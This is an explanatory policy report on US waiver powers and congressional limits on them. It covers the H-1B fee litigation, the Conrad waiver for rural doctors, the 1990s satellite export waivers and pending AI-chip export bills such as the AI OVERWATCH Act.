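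Mullin also testified that more than 200,000 applicants had paid the $100,000 and that those who sought an exemption waited about seven and a half months (Financial Express' *Over 2 Lakh H-1B applicants paid $100,000 fee each* (2026)). The first figure cannot be right, because it implies more than $20 billion in payments. Selby, a USCIS official, counted 85 payments by February 15 in a sworn statement (*Declaration*, 2026), and the White House counted just over 700 petitions by September. Mullin said that those who paid got a decision in about 15 days, so he probably confused the payment with USCIS's much smaller fee for fast processing. His figure for the exemption wait is therefore unreliable too.

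Selby also reported that cap-exempt employers' petitions for workers abroad had fallen by about 87% from the same months a year earlier. The decline cost USCIS about $28 million in ordinary fees, more than three times the $8.5 million it collected from the new payment. Like Nvidia and AMD's promised 15%, the payment let a private party pay to avoid a government restriction, which suggests extraction. But it mostly deterred petitions, and a government that mainly wanted money would have charged less.

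The staffing company Global Nurse Force and its fellow plaintiffs argued in their *Complaint* (2025) that the exception process was "Ripe for Abuse". The proclamation's wording supports them, since it allows the secretary to exempt one outsourcing company and refuse its closest rival. However, the record so far shows almost no exemptions, which is poor evidence of favoritism.

### Three district courts and an extension

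In December 2025, Judge Beryl Howell in Washington ruled against the Chamber, finding that Congress had given the president broad authority to restrict entry. The Chamber and the universities appealed.

Judge Leo Sorokin in Boston disagreed on June 8, 2026, in a case brought by 20 states. He held that the payment was a tax Congress had not authorized and threw out the agencies' policy for collecting it. In July, a federal appeals court refused to suspend his ruling (Raymond, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*).

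On September 18, three days before the restriction was due to expire, Trump nevertheless extended it until September 21, 2027. He kept the exemptions for workers, companies and industries (Caldwell, *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B visa fee requirement for another year*, 2026). The White House said that the largest IT staffing and outsourcing companies had cut their H-1B registrations from 24,946 to 2,055 (Hindustan Times, *$100,000 H-1B visa fee extended by another year*, 2026). It credited both the fee and a new lottery that favors higher-paid workers, so the figures don't show how much either contributed.

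On September 30 Judge Haywood Gilliam in California blocked the payment in the Global Nurse Force case, including under the extension. He wrote that the agencies had gone beyond interpreting the proclamation and "set their own criteria" for collecting the payment and granting exceptions, without public comment and without considering alternatives or employers' reliance on the old system (Mint's *Trump’s $100,000 H-1B fee hits legal hurdle*). In *Trump v. Hawaii*, by contrast, officials' treatment of waiver applicants had not affected the result.

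The government appealed that ruling too. By late October USCIS had begun approving some petitions without the payment, according to a law firm cited in Hindustan Times' *US starts approving H-1B petitions without Trump’s $100,000 fee* (2026). But USCIS says it intends to collect the fee if the court orders no longer apply (National Law Review, *Federal Court Issues New Order Blocking Agency Implementation of $100,000 H-1B Fee*, 2026).

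DHS has proposed a regular fee of $103,265 for every petition under the annual cap, which would reverse much of the earlier arrangement. Universities hiring outside the cap would not pay the fee, while technology companies would pay it even for many graduates already in the country.

### The Conrad program for foreign doctors

About 16,000 foreign doctors train in American hospitals on J-1 exchange visas, according to National Law Review's *Immigration and the Health Care Workforce* (2026). They must normally spend two years in their home countries before they can return on a work visa. In 1994 Congress created a waiver of this rule for doctors who agree to work where Americans lack medical care. The program is named after Kent Conrad, then a senator from North Dakota.

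A doctor first finds an employer in an area the federal government has designated as short of medical care. The state health department then chooses which applicants to support, and the State Department and USCIS review the request. The doctor must start within 90 days of receiving the waiver and work there full time for three years. A doctor who breaks the agreement generally must then satisfy the two-year rule.

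Each state could originally support 20 doctors a year. Congress raised the limit to 30 in 2002, which allows up to 1,500 across the 50 states. In 2004 it let states use five of these places for clinics outside shortage areas that treat patients from inside them, and it has since raised that number to 10. These changes widened the relief, but hospitals had to get them through Congress, and the new limits were public. States that need more than 30 doctors cannot use places that other states leave empty.

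The program was due to end in 1996, but Congress has renewed it repeatedly, sometimes for several years and sometimes for a few months as part of a spending law. It lapsed briefly during the government shutdown in autumn 2025. A lapse does little immediate harm because the end date applies to when doctors obtained J-1 status, so those already training can still qualify.

The evidence on whether doctors stay is encouraging but limited. Kahn, Hagopian and Johnson (2010) found that participants in Washington State typically stayed with their first employer for about two years beyond their commitment, which is useful to a town with no other doctor. Some may also have stayed for their immigration cases, since one route to permanent residence requires five years of work in a shortage area. The Government Accountability Office said in 2006 that nobody had adequate national data on where doctors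 with these waivers worked.

Employers gain a worker who cannot easily leave. In 2007 the *Las Vegas Sun* reported that some Nevada employers had overworked their foreign doctors and sent them to treat patients outside the areas they were supposed to serve. A duty to serve a particular area can protect the public only if the state checks where the doctor works.

### Why the doctors' waiver gets used

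| | Travel ban waiver | H-1B exemption | Conrad waiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Consular and border officers | Secretary of homeland security | A state selects; federal agencies approve |
| Annual limit | None | None | 30 per state |
| Duty after approval | None in the proclamation | None in the proclamation | Three years in a shortage area |
| Duration | Ended with the ban in 2021 | To September 2027, while courts block the payment | Since 1994, with renewals |

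The only waiver with a cap is also the one people can reliably get, partly because the state health departments that choose the doctors also want more of them. Consular officers had no such incentive under the travel ban, because they got no credit for admitting a student and a bad decision could end their careers. The cap also gives each state a known number of places, so hospitals can recruit with some confidence that the waiver will be available.

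No numerical rule stops DHS from refusing every request for an H-1B exemption or exempting every technology company, and it does not have to publish its reasons. The department's stated policy has been strict, but a new secretary could loosen it for a few favored companies without asking Congress.

Waivers for doctors are also unusually easy to defend, since even legislators who want less immigration have constituents who cannot get a doctor's appointment. Congress has kept renewing the Conrad program for 30 years, which it might not have done for a similar program for software engineers.

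Holland & Knight warned, in Mondaq's *A look at national interest exceptions and the $100,000 H-1B fee*, that the H-1B payment could disrupt the usual route from J-1 training through a Conrad waiver to an H-1B job. The USCIS guidance spares most doctors who make that change inside the United States. It does not protect rural hospitals that recruit directly from abroad, which would again depend on the secretary for an exception if the courts revive the payment.

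## Limits on waiver power and what they changed

Congress gave the rural doctors' waiver a cap and an end date, but most waiver powers have neither. Legislators have also tried holding votes to block waivers, requiring reports that explain them and letting courts review them. In 1998 Congress went further and took a decision about satellite exports away from the president for 14 years. Several bills would now apply some of these methods to AI chips.

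### Why courts accept waivers

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to make laws, so a statute that lets an official waive a legal requirement needs justification. The Supreme Court supplied one in *Field v. Clark* (1892). The Tariff Act of 1890 exempted sugar, coffee and a few other goods from duty. It required the president to suspend the exemption for any country whose tariffs he considered "reciprocally unequal and unreasonable". Importers, including the Chicago retailer Marshall Field, argued that this let him make tariff law. The Court agreed that Congress may not give away its power to legislate but held that it had not done so. Congress had set the duties itself, and the president only determined whether the condition for imposing them had been met.

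In *Clinton v. City of New York* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down the Line Item Veto Act by six votes to three. The act let the president sign a bill and then, within five days, cancel particular spending items or tax breaks in it. President Clinton had used it to cancel, among other provisions, a Medicaid measure that benefited New York. The Court held that this amounted to repealing part of a statute, which only Congress can do.

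The justices distinguished Clinton's action from the president's role under the 1890 tariff law. Under that law, the president acted on conditions that arose after Congress passed it, had to act once he found that those conditions existed, and carried out Congress's policy by acting. Clinton had relied on the same facts as Congress to reject a choice it had made days earlier.

Most waivers pass this test easily. When BIS licenses a chip sale, it decides a case that Congress never considered, and the restriction still applies to the next exporter. The border-barrier waivers come closer to failing because the secretary sets aside whole statutes whenever he thinks it necessary. Courts have upheld them partly because those statutes stay in force everywhere else. None of these rulings requires a demanding standard, so courts will normally uphold a statute that requires only a national-interest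 determination.

### What *Chadha* did to disapproval votes

For decades Congress kept a veto over how officials used the power it delegated to them. *INS v. Chadha* (1983) concerned a waiver subject to such a veto. Immigration law let the attorney general suspend a deportation that would cause extreme hardship, and it let either house of Congress reverse the suspension. An immigration judge suspended the deportation of Jagdish Chadha, who had overstayed his student visa, and in 1975 the House reversed the decision.

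The Supreme Court ruled for Chadha by seven votes to two, holding that an action by Congress that changes someone's legal rights must pass both houses and go to the president. Justice Byron White objected in dissent that nearly 200 statutory provisions contained legislative vetoes, and that Congress had given away power on the understanding that it could take it back. The Court struck down the veto but left the attorney general's power in place.

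With every member voting, a one-house veto required 218 votes in the House, while enacting a disapproval resolution that the president opposes requires 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. House majorities against China's trade status in the early 1990s therefore could not end it.

Arms sales provide a longer record. A 1976 law let Congress block a major sale if both houses voted against it, without the president's signature. In 1986 Congress replaced this with a joint resolution, which the president can veto, and soon passed one against a missile sale to Saudi Arabia. President Reagan vetoed it, and the Senate fell one vote short of overriding him. In 2019 President Trump vetoed three resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Congress has never stopped an arms sale with one of these resolutions.

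The advance notice has had more effect than the votes. Reagan dropped the shoulder-fired Stinger missiles from the Saudi package to save the rest of it. Administrations also usually consult the leaders of the foreign affairs committees before formally announcing a sale, and often wait if one of them objects. But this is a custom, and in 2019 the administration got around it by declaring an emergency.

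### What ECRA keeps from the public and the courts

Voters and rival companies rarely learn enough about a chip license to object to it. ECRA exempts license applications, licenses and BIS's decisions from the Freedom of Information Act. The Secretary of Commerce may release them only if he determines that this is in the national interest. The chair or senior minority member of a responsible committee can also request the records. The committee can publish them if it makes a similar finding, as the House Foreign Affairs Committee did in November 2026.

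Secrecy has a sound purpose, since applications can reveal prices, customers and technical details to competitors. But ECRA's secrecy also covers the government's own decisions. BIS could explain why it approved a buyer without revealing what the buyer paid, but the law does not require an explanation.

ECRA also exempts BIS from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make decisions and how courts review them. A company refused a license usually cannot ask a judge whether BIS acted arbitrarily, though it can still claim that BIS violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded the statute. Companies facing civil penalties do get a hearing. The limits on court review matter even more when BIS grants a license, because a refused applicant knows about the refusal and can appeal within the bureau, while a competitor may never hear of an approval.

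### The satellite waivers of the 1990s

After the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, the United States stopped American companies from sending satellites to China for launch. Congress wrote the ban into law in February 1990 and let the president waive it in the national interest. American satellite makers wanted to use Chinese rockets because they were cheap. Presidents Bush and Clinton signed more than a dozen waivers over the next eight years.

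The Pentagon worried less about the satellites than about the engineers who traveled with them, because a rocket that can launch a satellite reliably has much in common with a long-range missile. In February 1996, a Chinese rocket carrying a satellite built by the American company Loral crashed just after liftoff. Insurers wanted outsiders to check China's explanation of the crash, and a Loral executive led the review. Loral gave the findings to the Chinese without a license. The Pentagon concluded in 1997 that this had harmed national security, and the Justice Department opened a criminal investigation.

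On February 18, 1998, Clinton signed a waiver for another Loral satellite, ChinaSat 8. The Justice Department had warned that this could weaken its case, because a jury might doubt that Loral's conduct was serious if the president had just approved a similar project. Loral's chairman, Bernard Schwartz, had been the largest individual donor to the Democratic Party in 1997. When the *New York Times* reported the waiver that April, Republicans accused Clinton of selling it.

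The Justice Department's campaign finance task force found no evidence that Schwartz's money had influenced Clinton, and prosecutors charged nobody with trading donations for the waiver. A House committee led by Christopher Cox reported in 1999 that Loral and Hughes, another satellite maker, had helped China make its rockets more reliable. Loral settled the export case in 2002 for $20 million, and ChinaSat 8 never flew on a Chinese rocket.

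The earlier waivers also count against the accusation. Bush had signed waivers too, so Loral received the usual treatment, although the criminal investigation gave Clinton an unusual reason to refuse. The evidence of industry influence is stronger for an earlier decision. Satellite makers had lobbied openly to have the Commerce Department license their exports instead of the stricter State Department, and Clinton agreed in 1996 against the advice of Secretary of State Warren Christopher.

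### Fourteen years without discretion

In the defense bill Clinton signed in October 1998, Congress reversed his 1996 decision. From March 15, 1999, the State Department licensed commercial satellites as munitions, under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), and the president could not move them back. Before an export to China, he also had to certify to Congress that it would not measurably improve Chinese missiles. The waiver clause in the 1990 law survived, but American satellites stopped flying on Chinese rockets after 1999.

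The new law applied to every country. An American company could now need a munitions license to sell a satellite part to a customer in Canada or France. The controls also still applied after the part was built into a foreign satellite, which gave foreign manufacturers a reason to avoid American components. The French company Alcatel began selling satellites as "ITAR-free", and China launched some of them.

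Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman who voted for the 1998 measure, now considers it a mistake. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), he argues that it gave competitors a reason to develop products without American technology, and that Congress would repeat the mistake by passing the new chip bills.

The size of the damage is disputed. Industry estimates put the American share of commercial satellite manufacturing at about two thirds or more in the 1990s and 25 to 50 percent a decade later, depending on which satellites they counted. But demand for satellites collapsed after the telecom boom ended around 2000, and European manufacturers had merged and improved. The 1990s peak also included large American-built fleets such as Iridium. The ITAR-free satellites are good evidence that the controls lost American suppliers some sales, but not that they caused the whole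 decline.

In 2012 the Defense and State Departments told Congress that export licensing for most communications satellites could safely return to the Commerce Department. A law signed in January 2013 let the president make that change, which took effect in 2014. Congress kept the ban on exports to China and let the president waive it case by case in the national interest, after notifying Congress.

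Tiahrt's strongest point is that correcting the rule took longer because the executive could not do it without another act of Congress. But he treats the rule's breadth and its rigidity as one problem. Most of the cost came from applying munitions controls to allied customers, and Congress kept the restriction on China when it fixed that mistake. A ban limited to China might have cost far less, even without a waiver.

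### How the limits have performed

The closest thing to an official standard for waivers is Recommendation 2017-7, which is nonbinding. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that studies how other agencies work, issued it in 2017. The conference advises agencies to write rules that do not routinely need waivers, and to consider revising a rule after granting many similar waivers. Agencies should treat similar applicants alike and publish their criteria and procedures. They should also consider inviting public comment and, where practicable, publish written explanations of their decisions.

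Published criteria and reasons are only some of the limits that Congress and agencies have tried.

| Limit | Where tried | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset | Huawei's temporary license, China's trade waiver | Forced regular decisions, which nearly always favored renewal |
| Cap | Rural doctors | Held, because only Congress could raise it |
| Published decisions | Tariff exclusions | Let researchers test for favoritism but did not prevent it |
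| Inspector general | Steel and aluminum tariffs | Brought off-the-record contacts to light after the fact |
| Reports to Congress | Arms sales | Led presidents to change some sales in advance |
| Disapproval vote | Arms sales, China's trade waiver | Stopped neither after 1983 |
| Court review | H-1B fee, border barriers | Blocked the fee in two cases; achieved almost nothing where Congress had restricted lawsuits |

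A sunset works best when the official who wants the waiver needs someone else's agreement to extend it. BIS could extend Huawei's license by itself, so the deadline did little to constrain it. Caps also work best when officials cannot loosen them alone. Officials cannot exceed the limit of 30 doctors per state, but the 50% cap on chips for China grows with US chip sales, and BIS can rewrite it.

BIS follows the recommendation reasonably well on criteria, since its January 2026 rule specifies what exporters must prove, but does badly on explanations. Publishing explanations of representative decisions, as the recommendation proposes, would be a way around the confidentiality problem. BIS could describe an approval for a large Chinese internet company, and how it weighed the Pentagon's concerns, without naming the company.

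The recommendation is less useful when a president makes the decision himself. Clinton's satellite waivers and Trump's H200 decision both came from the White House, and better agency procedures would not have changed that.

### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Brian Mast's AI OVERWATCH Act would apply the arms-sale procedure to AI chips. FDD Action (2026), which supports the bill, says it would let Congress make sure chip sales protect national security. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025) would require a license to send advanced data center chips to companies based in China, Russia or four other countries. BIS would have to send each application to two committees at least 30 days before approving it. Three versions of the bill differ on what happens next.

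| | House bill, December 2025 | Senate bill, April 2026 | Mast's amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disapproval vote | Yes, with fast-track rules | No | Yes, without fast-track rules |
| Most powerful chips | Temporary ban, then licenses | BIS must always refuse | BIS must always refuse |
| General licenses | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Licenses already issued | Canceled | Canceled | Canceled |
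| Exemption for "trusted" US companies | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The vote under the House bill would be even harder to win than the votes on China's trade status. Congress would have to enact the resolution within the 30 days, and the Constitution gives a president ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. If he used all ten days, both houses would have to pass the resolution in less than three weeks and then override his veto in the time left. The trade law gave Congress at least 15 working days after a veto to override it. In the House, the fast-track rule would apply only after a committee had approved the resolution.

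The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) therefore gives up little by dropping the vote. Its certifications could matter more. BIS would have to certify that the government has no information indicating that the buyer supports China's military, intelligence or surveillance capabilities. BIS would struggle to certify this for Tencent while the Pentagon lists it as a Chinese military company. But no court would check the certification, and the bill sets no penalty for a careless one.

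Mast's version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would let a disapproval resolution name the buyer and the number of chips but disclose nothing else from the license. ECRA normally keeps both facts secret. Even a resolution with no chance of passing could make them public while the license was still pending.

None of the three versions contains a waiver clause, but each gives officials discretion in other provisions. Under the original House bill, BIS would have refused every license until 14 days after the administration sent Congress a security strategy, so the administration could have ended the ban sooner by submitting the strategy quickly. The text Mast's committee approved in January banned Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, for at least two years, according to Bloomberg Law's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales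 After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026).

The Senate bill would require BIS to refuse licenses for any chip at or above the performance ceiling in the January rule. For chips first marketed after January 1, 2026, it would set a much lower ceiling. A new chip with a third of the H200's processing performance could be banned while the H200 remained eligible for a license. Like the January rule, this would favor Nvidia's and AMD's existing products over newer American chips. Starting two years after the administration files its strategy, BIS could permit banned chips by changing these thresholds, if a committee of several agencies agreed and officials consulted Congress.

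"Trusted" American companies could send chips to their own data centers in most other countries without a license. To qualify, a company would have to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States, limit ownership from countries such as China to 10%, and meet security and audit requirements. American cloud companies already have an advantage in Malaysia and four other countries, and the exemption would extend it to most of the world. A large company with many data centers at home could qualify easily, but the requirements would exclude an American startup that built mostly abroad. BIS would only have to "consider options" for including companies from allied countries.

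An earlier bill, H.R. 5022, would reverse the default. According to Congress.wiki, it would block each chip shipment to China unless Congress passed a resolution approving it, with narrow exceptions such as humanitarian uses and US embassies. Legislators would have to vote on individual customers, which would move much of the lobbying from BIS to Congress.

### GAIN AI and remote access

In 2025, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, proposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chip companies serve American customers before exporting to China and other countries of concern. Like the later bill, it exempted trusted American companies that kept control of their chips abroad. The Senate included it in its defense bill, which passed 77–20 that October, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025).

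Negotiators dropped this export limit that December, after a lobbying campaign that Nvidia led and the White House backed, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Huang had called the bill "detrimental" to the United States. Banks told him at the December 2026 hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat it. Huang said he did not recall calling the bill detrimental and did not know its details. Microsoft, which buys large numbers of Nvidia's chips, had supported the bill, so big technology companies were on both sides.

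BIS adopted much of the idea anyway. Banks says the January 2026 rule incorporated the core principles of GAIN AI, and the rule's certification about American orders supports his claim. The rule was much better for Nvidia than the statute would have been, because it combined the priority for American customers with permission to sell the H200, and because BIS can change the rule without Congress.

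The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS more power. According to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (2026), it would let Commerce require a license for remote use of controlled equipment when that use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The bill would settle the doubt about whether BIS had authority for its November 2026 rule on data centers. But BIS would still choose whom to license and whom to exempt, under ECRA's usual secrecy. The House has passed the bill, but it will lapse in January 2027 unless the Senate acts.

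### The defense bill in December 2026

The AI OVERWATCH Act came closest to becoming law through the annual defense bill. In July Banks got a version into the Senate's text, along with the MATCH Act on chipmaking equipment and the Chip Security Act on tracking exported chips. The House had passed a defense bill with no comparable provisions. Eastland reports that on December 3, 2026, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott gave the last approval negotiators needed to include all three. Both houses still had to pass the final bill, and its text was not yet public.

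Senate drafters cut the ban on the most powerful chips from two years to 18 months, according to *Tech* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), a news item on Banks's website. Lau and colleagues described the version that lawmakers circulated in November as a permanent ban, while Eastland reported in December a ban of at least 18 months. *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) presented the Senate version as writing Trump's own policy into law, since he already opposed selling these chips to China. The ban would then constrain him mainly if he changed his mind, as he did about the H20.

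By early November, the administration had negotiated over the bills but had not endorsed them. The White House added the remote-access provisions to the AI OVERWATCH Act, and officials gave technical advice on the MATCH Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

Industry opposed all three measures. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirement "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", as Tiahrt notes. But days before the hearing, Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud customers abroad to use its own software for locating chips. This weakens the claim that tracking may be infeasible, although a company may find its own system less burdensome than one that Commerce designs.

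Equipment makers won a change to the MATCH Act. Earlier drafts would have barred companies such as ASML, the Dutch manufacturer of chipmaking machines, from servicing restricted machines already in China. The revised text would let them ask the US government for permission. That avoids shutting down a factory over a routine repair, but also creates another license for companies to seek.

If Congress enacts an 18-month ban in December 2026, it could end as early as June 2028. BIS could then begin licensing Blackwell chips for China, unless the final bill also includes the Senate's permanent prohibition.
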